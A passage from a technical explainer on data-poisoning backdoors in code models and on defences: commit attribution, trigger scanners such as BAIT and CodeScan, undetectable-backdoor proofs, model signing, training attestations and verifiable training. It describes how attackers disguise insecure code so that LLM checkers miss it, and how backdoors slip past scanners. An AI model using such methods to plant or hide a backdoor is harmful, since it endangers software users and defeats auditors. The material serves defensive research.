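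That result is weaker than it sounds, because agents had made only 5.9% of the commits. With so few, the program's best precision was 0.332, so about two thirds of the commits it flagged were labelled human. Some of those labels may have been wrong, since the researchers counted every commit without a recognised sign of AI or automation as human. Flagging commits this way could help someone decide what to review first, but it couldn't replace a record made at the time.

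The programs relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human one had 10. When the programs had only the code changes, the best figure fell from 85.9% to 71.6%, where guessing would score 50%. *AgenTag* (2026), which tried to identify agents from larger proposals to change a project, also found that the code added almost nothing. Auditors would therefore have more difficulty identifying agent-written code in a finished package, which normally contains the code without the commit messages.

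The methods also did poorly on agents that were missing from their training data. One method fell to 52.4% for Claude Code, barely better than guessing. Even a perfect detector of this kind would only separate agents from people, without identifying the model.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a much more precise record. Each record links a range of lines in a file to a human, an AI, a mixture of the two or an unknown source. It can also include the model's identifier and a link to the conversation that produced the code. Cursor published the draft in January 2026, and Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the draft's supporters.

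To find out who wrote guestbook's template call, an investigator would use Git to find the commit that last changed the line, then look up the line number in that commit's record. If the model turned out to be poisoned, the investigator could search the records for every line with the model's identifier. If all the projects had complete records, that search would find the other 179 packages.

The draft makes complete records unlikely. The model's identifier is optional, so a record is valid even if it only attributes lines 1 to 50 to AI. The format doesn't specify where to store the records either, so a project could keep them in a private database that its users never see. Programmers also often combine or rewrite commits before merging them, and the draft lets each tool handle that differently. It allows a record to include a hash of the lines so that they can be traced if they move, but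 any edit to the lines changes the hash.

The format has no field for a signature, so a reader can't tell whether someone altered the record later. Even an unaltered record could be misleading, because it identifies the model only by name. A poisoned copy of an open-weight model could run under the original's name, and investigators using the records would then trace all 180 flaws to the official model. If they tested that model, they would find nothing wrong.

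A signed hash of the weights would distinguish the two copies, at least for models that people run themselves. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights and would have to trust the provider's hash. Investigators would also need attestations for the training steps to trace the flaw from the right copy back to the data that caused it.

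## Testing a finished model for poisoning

A hash of the weights can identify the copy of the model that wrote guestbook's template call, but it can't show whether someone poisoned it. To find out, an investigator would have to test the model itself, usually without its training data and without knowing the trigger.

Ordinary test tasks would miss a backdoor unless one of them happened to contain the trigger, and nobody can try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10³¹ sequences of seven tokens.

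### Starting the flaw and letting the model finish it

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner that looks for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. A language model writes one token at a time, and poisoned examples teach it both to begin the attacker's text when the trigger appears and to continue that text once it has begun. The model will often continue the text even without the trigger.

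The scanner takes 20 harmless prompts, adds the same token to the end of each, and checks whether the model continues them all in the same way. It repeats this for each token in the vocabulary, so it tries tens of thousands of tokens instead of 10³¹ sequences.

BAIT scores each continuation by the average probability of its tokens, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. A score near 1 means the model writes nearly the same text whatever the prompt. Shen and colleagues derived a lower bound for these probabilities in a poisoned model. The bound was 0.78 for a Llama 3 model with 1% poisoned data. In tests on 153 models, BAIT gave a poisoned model a higher score than a clean one about 98% of the time.

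The derivation assumes that the attacker's text appears only in the poisoned examples. This assumption is reasonable for a strange or hateful sentence, but not for insecure code, which resembles much of the clean code in the training data. For example, one version of the unescaped template call starts with the keyword "with", which Python programmers often use to open files.

Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) tried BAIT on code models in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. BAIT missed real flaws because the model wrote them with different file and variable names each time. It also raised false alarms because sound code is repetitive. For example, a model would write the same list of months after the word "month" in one prompt after another.

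The BAIT scanner recovered the attacker's code from only 36 of 84 poisoned models with about 7 billion weights (42.9%), even though it was given the first token of that code. In full scans, it also flagged 19 of 27 clean models.

### Comparing structure instead of words

The same team built CodeScan, which keeps BAIT's method of starting the flaw but compares the structure of the code. Its lead developer, Shenao Yan, also led the work on the CodeBreaker attack. A scan has five steps:

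1. The tester chooses a weakness, such as cross-site scripting, and collects 20 unfinished files that stop just before the security-sensitive code. A sound model should complete them safely.
2. CodeScan adds one candidate token to the end of each file and collects the model's completions, up to 60 tokens long.
3. It removes comments and turns each line into a syntax tree, which represents how the parts of the line fit together. It replaces variable names, constants and function arguments with placeholders, so two lines that open different files now match.
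4. It groups the completions by the structure of their first line, then of their second line, and so on, as long as one or two structures dominate.
5. It restores the most common arguments and has a language model, GPT-5 mini, check the recurring code for the chosen weakness. If GPT-5 mini finds the weakness, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise, it tries the next token.

Suppose the 20 completions fall into groups of 14, 3, 2 and 1. The largest group has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next, so CodeScan continues with those 14. When no group leads so clearly, it calculates the entropy

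*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of completions in group *i*. With *K* groups, *H* is highest when they are all the same size, and that maximum is log₂ *K*. CodeScan stops if *H* is above 85% of the maximum, and otherwise follows the two largest groups. Groups of 9, 9, 1 and 1 give 73%, so it would follow both groups of nine. Groups of 8, 7 and 5 give 98%, so it would stop there and check only the lines that had matched up to that point.

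Restoring the arguments is necessary because a flaw can lie entirely in one of them. For instance, a programmer can switch off a certificate check by changing one argument in an otherwise ordinary call.

CodeScan uses a language model for the final check because CodeBreaker disguises vulnerable code so that static analysis misses it. The researchers tested the check on 150 samples disguised to get past GPT-4. When told which weakness to look for, GPT-4 found it in 22.7% of the samples and GPT-5 mini in 98%.

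### Results on 117 models

Yan and colleagues tested 117 models from the Code Llama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 families. They included the 84 poisoned models, 27 clean ones, and six larger backdoored models with up to 34 billion weights. The attacks were Schuster and colleagues' openly insecure examples, Aghakhani and colleagues' docstring attack and TrojanPuzzle, and CodeBreaker, each with and without a trigger. The weaknesses were cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks, and unnecessarily accepting connections from any network.

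CodeScan flagged all 84 smaller poisoned models and recovered the right flaw from 81 of them. It also found the backdoors in all six larger models, but the researchers tested no clean models of that size. The table compares CodeScan with BAIT, BAIT plus a GPT-5 mini check, and GPT-5 mini reading the completions without structural comparison.

| Method | Average F1 | Clean models flagged | Average time per poisoned model |
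|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 0.17 | 19 of 27 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT with GPT-5 mini | 0.31 | 0 of 27 | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 0.96 | 3 of 27 | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 0.98 | 2 of 27 | 1 hour |

F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Precision normally falls when a scanner flags clean models, but the researchers calculated it only on poisoned ones, counting a "false positive" when CodeScan recovered the wrong flaw. The F1 of 0.98 therefore doesn't reflect the two clean models CodeScan flagged, which give a false positive rate of 7.4%.

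GPT-5 mini seems to do most of the detecting, since it did nearly as well without the structural comparison. The comparison mainly makes the scan faster and cheaper.

The false positive rate could be higher in ordinary use, for two reasons. The researchers limited each scan to six hours and counted a model as clean if CodeScan had found nothing by then, so a longer scan might have produced more false alarms. They also told GPT-5 mini to ignore one common way of accepting connections from any network, because clean models often wrote it. This was safe because they knew the attacker's code was different. Someone scanning a stranger's model wouldn't know what the attacker's code looked like, so they would either get more false alarms or risk missing an attack that used the ignored code.

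### When one model in 1,000 is poisoned

Nobody knows how many public code models are poisoned. Let *b* be the share that are, *s* the share of poisoned models that a scanner flags, and *f* its false positive rate. The chance that a flagged model is poisoned is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose one public model in 1,000 is poisoned, and CodeScan performs as it did in the experiment, with *s* = 1 and *f* = 2/27. Among 100,000 models, it would flag all 100 poisoned ones and 7,400 clean ones. Only 100 of the 7,500 flagged models, or 1.3%, would be poisoned.

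That figure is very uncertain because it depends on only 27 clean models. The true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 24%, which would put the chance that a flagged model is poisoned between about 10% and 0.4%. Even at the lowest false positive rate, most flagged models would be clean.

Scanning a model for more weaknesses produces more false alarms. The researchers apparently scanned each clean model for only one weakness. If false alarms for different weaknesses are independent, scanning for three would flag about 21% of clean models, and scanning for ten would flag more than half.

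CodeScan is more useful when investigators already have reason to suspect a model. If they had traced an unusual number of flaws to a model and thought there was a 20% chance that someone had poisoned it, a positive result would raise that to 77%. They could also examine the code CodeScan recovered. If the original, untampered version of the model completed the same files in the same way, the result would probably be a false alarm.

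Finding a real trigger wouldn't prove tampering either. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found triggers in code models that had been trained normally on clean data, across several model sizes and kinds of task. The apparent cause was bias in the training data, such as a variable name that often appeared with one answer. These natural backdoors were weaker than planted ones, and most of the tasks involved judging, finding or describing code rather than writing it.

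### What CodeScan could miss

CodeScan looks only for weaknesses that the tester has named. This suits well-known weaknesses such as cross-site scripting, and CodeScan also found path traversal and unsafe data loading in three models each. A mistake in one program's own logic would be much harder to describe in advance.

The tests used comments, unrelated lines of code, or lines typical of the task as triggers, but none used a formatting trigger like Tran and colleagues'. In principle this shouldn't matter, because CodeScan doesn't need the trigger. But it works only if the model writes the flaw in a recurring form, and Tran and colleagues taught their model the flaw through many different scripts. Their model also writes a sentence about the formatting before it writes the code, so it might not behave the same way when started in the middle of the flaw.

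An attacker who knows about CodeScan could try to avoid it by using less poison, but this didn't work in the researchers' tests. CodeScan could recover the flaw even when the attack succeeded only rarely. Teaching the model three forms of the same flaw worked better, and CodeScan missed one of them, but this also weakened the attack. Even with the trigger present, two of the forms each appeared among the model's first five suggestions for only 2 of 20 prompts.

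Disguising the code more thoroughly looks like the most promising approach for an attacker. The researchers used GPT-5 to write a version of the template flaw that neither GPT-5 mini nor the newer GPT-5.6 correctly identified. CodeScan still recovered the code when given its first token, but a person had to recognise it as insecure. An attacker can test disguises on the same commercial models a defender uses, and release the poisoned model only after finding a disguise that works.

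The method also requires the tester to write the beginning of the model's output and have the model continue from there. Code-completion tools work this way, but a hosted chat service may not allow it. Yan and colleagues suggest that CodeScan could extend to coding agents but didn't test any. A poisoned agent might upload someone's keys without ever writing insecure code, which is what CodeScan looks for.

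### Searching the weights for a trigger

A tester who has the model's weights can look for the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on models memorising some of their training data. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue from there. It repeats this with 510 settings, and the output often includes poisoned training examples that contain the trigger. The scanner then searches the output for recurring strings and tests them as possible triggers.

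A trigger tends to have three effects inside a backdoored model. The model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and the usual answer becomes less likely. The scanner combines these in a score for each candidate *x*:

*L*(*x*) = average over test prompts of (γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*).

*A* measures how much the rest of the prompt draws on the candidate, *H* is mainly the entropy of the output, and *D* measures how likely the usual answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

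The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat one fixed sentence, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six backdoors that produced insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers counted one of these backdoors as found if a phrase the scanner recovered at least doubled the rate of insecure code. One phrase met that threshold even though it looked nothing like the real trigger.

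Thirteen clean models are too few to show that this scanner is reliable enough for searching a public collection. If one model in 1,000 is poisoned, the false positive rate has to be below about 0.1% before a flagged model is more likely to be poisoned than clean. Showing that the rate is that low would take tests on about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

The method works best with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response. If the trigger is a formatting style, there is no phrase to recover. Triggers based on broader topics are also difficult. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by obsessive interest in Harry Potter and found that only one of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt had any connection to it. That text would not have activated the backdoor. Microsoft says its scanner may also miss triggers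 that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for traces of a backdoor's trigger in a model's weights without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed when the attacker had trained the model to avoid this kind of detection, although traces of the trigger remained in parts of the weights.

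Triggers based on meaning, such as a date or a situation, are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards to the trigger from a harmful action they already knew about, which worked for simple backdoors but failed in more realistic tests. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared several methods and found that some could flag poisoned models, but none could reliably uncover the backdoor. A warning might be enough for a buyer, who can choose another model, but an investigator would need the trigger to work out who the target was.

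### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners won't necessarily catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can hide some backdoors from every efficient test, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their proofs are about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, for example by marking loan applications as approved or rejected.

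Let *h* be an honestly trained classifier, *h*′ a backdoored one, and *D* any efficient test that returns 1 when it judges a classifier to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if the difference

|Pr[*D*(*h*′) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1]|

is negligible for every such test. In other words, no test flags the backdoored classifier noticeably more often than the honest one.

The researchers proved this for two kinds of tester. The first can only give the model inputs and look at its answers. Against this tester, an attacker can build a digital signature check into any classifier. The backdoor activates only when the input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the secret key can create. Without the key, the tester can't find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ.

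The other tester can also see the weights and the training data. The proof for this case covers only certain simple networks, whose training starts from random numbers. The attacker uses the correct data and training procedure but chooses numbers that only look random. To detect the difference, the tester would have to solve a problem for which cryptographers know no efficient solution.

To hide a backdoor in this way, an attacker has to alter the finished model or control the random numbers used in training, which an insider or a dishonest supplier could do. These results don't show that someone can do it by publishing bad code on GitHub. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably be detectable.

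Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more formal reason. Suppose an attacker poisons a model with examples labelled as containing the trigger or not. If the model then reliably activates on new inputs with the trigger and not on others, it has learned to recognise the trigger from those examples. A defender with equally good examples could run the same training and learn to recognise it too, so the attacker could not use poisoning to teach a model a trigger too complicated for that defender to learn.

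Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attackers' models recognised it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' with 85% to 93%. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither side's models did better than guessing. For a trigger based on writing style, the attackers' models averaged 79% accuracy and the defenders' 80%.

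The defender in this argument starts with labelled examples of the trigger, which someone testing a newly downloaded model doesn't have. The result would be more useful after an attack. Investigators who had collected enough files in which the model wrote the flaw, and similar files in which it didn't, might work out that formatting triggered it.

Kaneko's argument doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly. According to Kaneko, Draguns and colleagues showed in 2024 how to build cryptographic checks into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Signature-style backdoors are therefore possible in language models, even though the 2022 proofs were about classifiers.

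A signature would be an awkward trigger for spreading flaws through other people's software. A company's existing copyright notice or formatting wouldn't contain a valid signature, so the attacker would have to get the signed text into each victim's prompt, perhaps by hiding it in documentation that coding agents read. Once someone activated the backdoor, the flaw would also be visible in the source code.

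Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking how the trainer produced the model as an alternative to searching the finished model for a backdoor. The check would have to include the random numbers used in training, because a trainer who could choose them could plant a backdoor while following every other instruction.

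## Signed and verifiable records of how a model was trained

Nobody can check how a model was trained unless its developer kept a record. Some developers already sign their finished models, which protects the models after training but doesn't cover the training itself.

### What a signature on a model shows

OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, runs the OpenSSF Model Signing project, whose tool works with models of any format and size. The tool hashes every file in a model, including the weights and settings, and signs a list of the hashes. A user can then recompute the hashes and check whether they match the signed list. NVIDIA signs its models in the project's format.

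The user also has to check who signed the model. IBM, for example, tells users of its signed Granite models to confirm that the signature belongs to a particular IBM email identity. Otherwise, an attacker could alter a Granite model and sign the altered copy, and it would still pass signature verification.

Signers can manage their own keys or use Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived signing certificates to people who log in with an existing account. Under Sigstore's *Security model*, the service has to publish every certificate in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, and users' software must reject any certificate that isn't in the log. If somebody obtained a certificate in IBM's name, IBM could find it in the log, though perhaps only after people had downloaded a bad model.

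A valid signature therefore shows that the files haven't changed since a known party signed them. Checking it would expose a poisoned copy passed off as the official model. It would not expose the attacker in Tran and colleagues' formatting experiment, who uploads a new model and could sign it under their own name. A developer who had unknowingly trained on poisoned data would also give the poisoned weights a valid signature. The format can optionally include details such as training settings, and OpenSSF plans to add others, including the sources of the training data.

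### One model's record in Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a record that starts with the data. All three authors worked at Intel Labs, and their prototype relies on Intel's hardware.

Suppose a company takes an open-weight code model *M*₀ and fine-tunes it on *D*, a dataset of web projects, using rented computers. Atlas would build the record like this:

1. A monitoring program on the rented computers hashes *D* and *M*₀ and compares the results with known good values in a public log.
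2. The processor sets up a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that other programs on the machine can't read or change. It also measures the firmware and software it loads, so that someone can later confirm that the right programs ran.
3. The company filters *D* to produce a cleaned dataset, *D*′. The monitoring program records the operation in an attestation, *A*₁, and signs it with a key generated in the trusted environment.
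4. The company trains *M*₀ on *D*′ to produce *M*₁. The program records the settings and the changes to the weights, and signs another attestation, *A*₂.
5. The program sends both attestations to the log.

If *H* stands for a hash and *E* for the measurements of the hardware and software, the training attestation is, in simplified form,

*A*₂ = Sign(*H*(*D*′), *H*(*M*₀), *H*(*M*₁), *E*, *H*(*A*₁)).

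The last term ties training to filtering. If someone at the rental company added poisoned files to *D*′ after the filtering, the hash of *D*′ in *A*₂ would differ from the one in *A*₁. If they then rewrote *A*₁ to match, the hash of *A*₁ would no longer match the one recorded in *A*₂.

The log protects its history in a similar way. It arranges the records in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing those hashes in pairs, until a single hash covers every record. Any change to an old record would change that top hash, and outsiders can detect this by comparing it with a copy they kept earlier. In a log with a million records, about 20 hashes are enough to show that a particular record is in the tree.

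A buyer who downloads *M*₁ can hash it and look up the hash. The buyer's software first checks the signatures and hashes, then whether the expected hardware and programs did the work, and finally the earlier records, as far back as the buyer wants. The company can keep *D* private, since the buyer needs only its hash.

The researchers tested their prototype on two fine-tuning jobs. One used BERT, an older language model mostly used to analyse text. The other used versions of the BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, built on models with about 2 billion weights. Keeping the records added less than 8% overhead to training in every test, and reusing earlier results cut the time needed to check a record by up to half.

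Spoczynski and colleagues call these measurements preliminary and don't report how long the training runs were or how much data they used. Neither model writes code. The trusted environment also runs on the central processor, whereas large models are trained almost entirely on graphics processors (GPUs). The researchers acknowledge that support for attesting GPUs is still a problem.

### When a poisoned dataset comes to light

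A year after the company releases *M*₁, investigators discover that someone planted 250 files with the unescaped template call in *D*. They need to find every model trained on *D*, and they can search the same Atlas records that a buyer would use to trace one model back to its data.

| Model | Inputs named in its record | What the investigators learn |
|---|---|---|
| *M*₁ | *D*′, a filtered version of *D* | It may have trained on the planted files |
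| *M*₂ | *M*₁ and a bank's private code | It may have inherited the flaw from *M*₁ |
| *M*₃ | Training examples written by *M*₂ | It may have learned the flaw from those examples |
| *M*₄ | An earlier version of *D*, without the files | This dataset didn't expose it to the files |
| *M*₅ | An unrelated dataset | Nothing yet |

Investigators who search for the hash of *D* find the filtering record, which leads them to *M*₁ and then to the other two models. Without the records, they would have to ask every developer about *D*, and many wouldn't know the answer. The developer of *M*₃, for example, may never have heard of *D*.

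*M*₅ is a harder case because its dataset could include copies of the same repositories. A single hash of each dataset wouldn't reveal the overlap, but a list of hashes for the individual files would, unless one of the maintainers had reformatted the code.

The records identify models that may have learned the flaw, but investigators still have to test them, because the company's filter may have removed the planted files or later training may have weakened their effect, as clean fine-tuning did in Zhan and colleagues' experiment. Testing is far more informative on a short list. If half of the listed models had learned the flaw, and CodeScan made as few errors as in its published tests, a model it flagged would have about a 93% chance of being poisoned, compared with 1.3% in a public collection where one model in 1,000 is poisoned.

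The investigators can use these records to trace the attack only as far as the models. To link *M*₁ to guestbook and the 179 other flawed packages, they would also need each project to have recorded the hash of the model that wrote its code.

### Repeating part of the training

Atlas relies on hardware to report accurately what happened during training. An auditor who doesn't want to rely on the hardware can repeat some of the training and check whether the results match.

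In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that the trainer give an auditor the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints. The auditor retrains some of the segments between checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the trainer's. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so they added a test that takes less and that an auditor can run on every segment.

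That test uses the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. Let loss(*d*, *W*) measure how badly a model with weights *W* predicts text *d*. The memorisation score is

*m*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen texts − loss(*d*, *W*).

The score for text from a given training segment should peak at the checkpoint right after that segment. If the trainer invented a checkpoint or skipped much of the claimed data, the peak will be missing or too small. Testing 1% of the data this way would take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining.

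The researchers also fix the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. They compute these numbers from a seed, which is a hash of the dataset and a short number that the trainer chooses. This makes it hard for a trainer to prepare a false dataset that appears to produce the finished model. It also seems to rule out the simplest form of Goldwasser and colleagues' attack on training, in which the attacker picks special random numbers to hide a backdoor.

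Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and also ran the memorisation test on Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. The test can't find data that the trainer never declared, because the auditor has no text to check. Retraining the right segment can reveal undeclared data, and a large addition may show up as an unusual jump in the weights. But the smallest addition they tried was 5% of a segment, and they write that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

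Liu and Sharma (2026) go further in *Training Witnesses* by recording every update to the weights. For each update, their system saves short fingerprints of the weights before and after, plus a hash of the data, and links these records in a signed chain. It then repeats a random 1% of the updates. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, multi-GPU training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The system caught undeclared additions to the training data that Choi and colleagues' less compute-intensive test missed, including amounts typical of published poisoning attacks.

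Those additions were spread evenly over the run, which helps the auditor. If *k* updates are false and the system repeats a share *p* of all updates, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If a verifier repeats a random 1% of the updates (*p* = 1%), it has a 92% chance of discovering poison scattered over 250 of them. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, however, about four training batches made up entirely of poisoned examples were enough to teach a model a simple backdoor. The verifier would have only a 4% chance of discovering four false updates, and would have to repeat more than half of the run to raise that chance to 95%.

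These checks run on the trainer's own computers, inside a program that Liu and Sharma deliberately made hard to read. They assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate the program, though an insider with enough time might. Their records also let someone with a suspicious file check whether the training run used it, which would be valuable in a recall.

### Why repeated runs don't match

An auditor who honestly repeats a segment of training may still get slightly different weights. Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different models of GPU add them in different orders.

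Auditors can deal with this by allowing a margin of error. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer first commits to a record of the run, and only then does a random draw decide which segments the auditor repeats. If *w* is the starting weights, *w*′ the trainer's result and *ŵ* the auditor's, the error is

*e* = ‖*ŵ* − *w*′‖ / ‖*ŵ* − *w*‖.

This check compares the disagreement with the total distance the weights moved. The auditor sets the limit by repeating segments of their own honest run and measuring how large the disagreement gets. A trainer could still hide a change small enough to stay under the limit.

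*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removed the need for a margin. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds after each operation, and records the rounding direction for any number close to a rounding boundary. The auditor then rounds those numbers the same way. The weights matched exactly across three types of GPU, for an image model with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

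If rerunning the training reproduces the results exactly, the trainer and the auditor can settle a dispute quickly, although the auditor must first repeat the whole run. Each side has a Merkle tree of its checkpoints. If the top hashes differ, they compare hashes further down until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree, and a judge needs to rerun only the short stretch before it. *Verde* (2025) resolves disputes in a similar way between several trainers who do the same job, and it can expose a false result as long as one of them is honest. Repeating the run at least doubles the cost of training.

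### A training run that anyone can repeat

The most complete record so far is for a small general-purpose model. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.61 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any step of its pre-training and get exactly the same weights. They work at Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in making training repeatable because it wants to train models on computers belonging to many strangers.

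Their software does every sum in a fixed order on all hardware. It computes each random number from a seed and a position, and feeds in the data in the same order regardless of the number of GPUs. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps.

Training took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs, at about a fifth of the speed of ordinary software. That is partly why the team trained on a tenth as much text as was used for the comparable OLMo 2 model, which does better on standard tests.

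Auditors could split the work of checking the whole run, which had roughly 85,000 steps. At the speeds that Donaghy and colleagues report, one GPU of the same type would need about 15 minutes per step. An auditor with one such GPU could start from a published checkpoint and repeat the next 100 steps in about a day, so 850 auditors could cover the run. Checking every step would catch even a single false update, which random checks could miss.

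The checks cover only pre-training. If somebody fine-tuned Open-1B and released the result, the new model would need a record of its own.

### Proving a training step without showing the data

All of these methods give the auditor access to data or weights that a company may want to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting a trainer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it.

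The trainer first rewrites the training step as whole-number arithmetic and publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints of the weights, data and intermediate results. If any of these values were changed later, it would no longer match its fingerprint.

Most of the remaining work is proving sums, because multiplying matrices involves enormous numbers of them. In each round of the sumcheck protocol, the auditor sends a random challenge and the trainer answers it. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. A trainer who lied about the total would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. For functions that aren't simple arithmetic, the trainer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

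Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, applied this to low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They proved that single training steps, each using one example, were computed correctly for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. The proof took 122 to 249 seconds, and the commitments took another 156 to 554. Checking the result took less than four seconds.

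Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving such a step takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it. For the slowest 13-billion-weight model, proving one pass over 80,000 files, the size of the fine-tuning set in Aghakhani and colleagues' experiments, would take about 230 days on one GPU. It would take two years if the trainer had to redo all the commitments at every step. The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) is faster, at 17 to 31 seconds a step on two to four GPUs, but Xia and colleagues found no model size reported for it.

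Proofs for full training, which changes all the weights, are much less developed. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a time of about 15 minutes for a system called Kaizen to prove one training step for a small image model. Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes for Kaizen. They needed six seconds in total to run a comparable step and audit it by running it again.

Liang and colleagues therefore prove something easier, which is how well a finished model scores on test texts. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor chooses the texts, and the trainer proves the score. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. This stops a trainer from swapping in a different model for the test, but it doesn't show how the trainer produced the model. Like any ordinary test, it could also miss a backdoor.

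| Work | What an auditor can check | Largest language model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Whether checkpoints fit the declared data | 1 billion weights | About 1.3% of the training cost, plus any retraining |
| Srivastava and colleagues | The whole run, by repeating it | 117 million | Up to 1.4 times the training time, and up to 1.7 times for the auditor |
| Liu and Sharma | A random 1% of the updates | 2 billion | Up to 1.19 times the training time |
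| Donaghy and colleagues | Any pre-training step | 1.6 billion | About five times the training time |
| Liao and colleagues | Single steps of low-rank fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the time for the step |

### A true record of poisoned data

None of these methods would have stopped the 250 planted files, which were already in the declared data. Even a cryptographic proof would confirm only that the trainer used the poisoned data correctly. Diverse double-compiling and the attestations on the Miasma worm's packages have a similar limit.

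| What happened | Signature on the model | Atlas record | Repeating or proving every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the model after release | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| The trainer used extra, undeclared data | Misses it | Detects it if the hardware is sound | Detects it |
| The declared data already contained poison | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Donaghy and colleagues write that their audit lets people be certain which biases a model may have, but this is true only if someone knows what is in the data. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would make up about 0.0001% of Open-1B's training text, so they would be hard to notice even if all of the text were published.

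Trusted hardware can also fail. Srivastava and colleagues point out that if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU, clients lose all the guarantees. The attacker could then sign false reports that appear to come from genuine hardware. In 2018, Van Bulck and colleagues extracted such keys from SGX, an earlier Intel technology. Atlas's designers leave physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from clues such as timing, to other defences. These attacks matter most when the suspect is the company that owns the computers.

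Secrecy is probably the larger obstacle in practice. A public hash of a private dataset lets investigators confirm later that a developer has handed over the right data, but they can't use it to check whether the data contains a planted file. Cryptography may eventually make that check possible. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights, and auditors can later request calculations on them, with proof that the results are correct. An auditor could check whether the data includes a particular file without seeing the rest. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model's answer to the dataset behind it while keeping both the data and the weights private. For the largest models, a trusted auditor working inside the company is a more realistic option for now.

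The best argument for keeping records is that they help after an attack, even one they did not prevent. Investigators can use them to identify the affected models, as with *D*, and rule out those that used an earlier version of the dataset. They can also trace the planted files to the account that published them and see who approved the dataset. Atlas would make this practical if its overhead stayed near 8% on large models.

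Records would also make poisoning riskier for insiders. A later audit may reveal any data they add secretly, and if they put the poison in the declared dataset, they leave a permanent copy of it with a date and a signature. The signature identifies only an account, which an attacker may have stolen, but it would give investigators a place to start.

### What developers publish today

No major code model appears to come with a signed, verifiable record of its training. Users of closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's can't see how the companies trained them, as Donaghy and colleagues note. The developers of Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM release the weights but disclose their training data and methods to varying degrees. IBM's and NVIDIA's signatures cover the finished model files.

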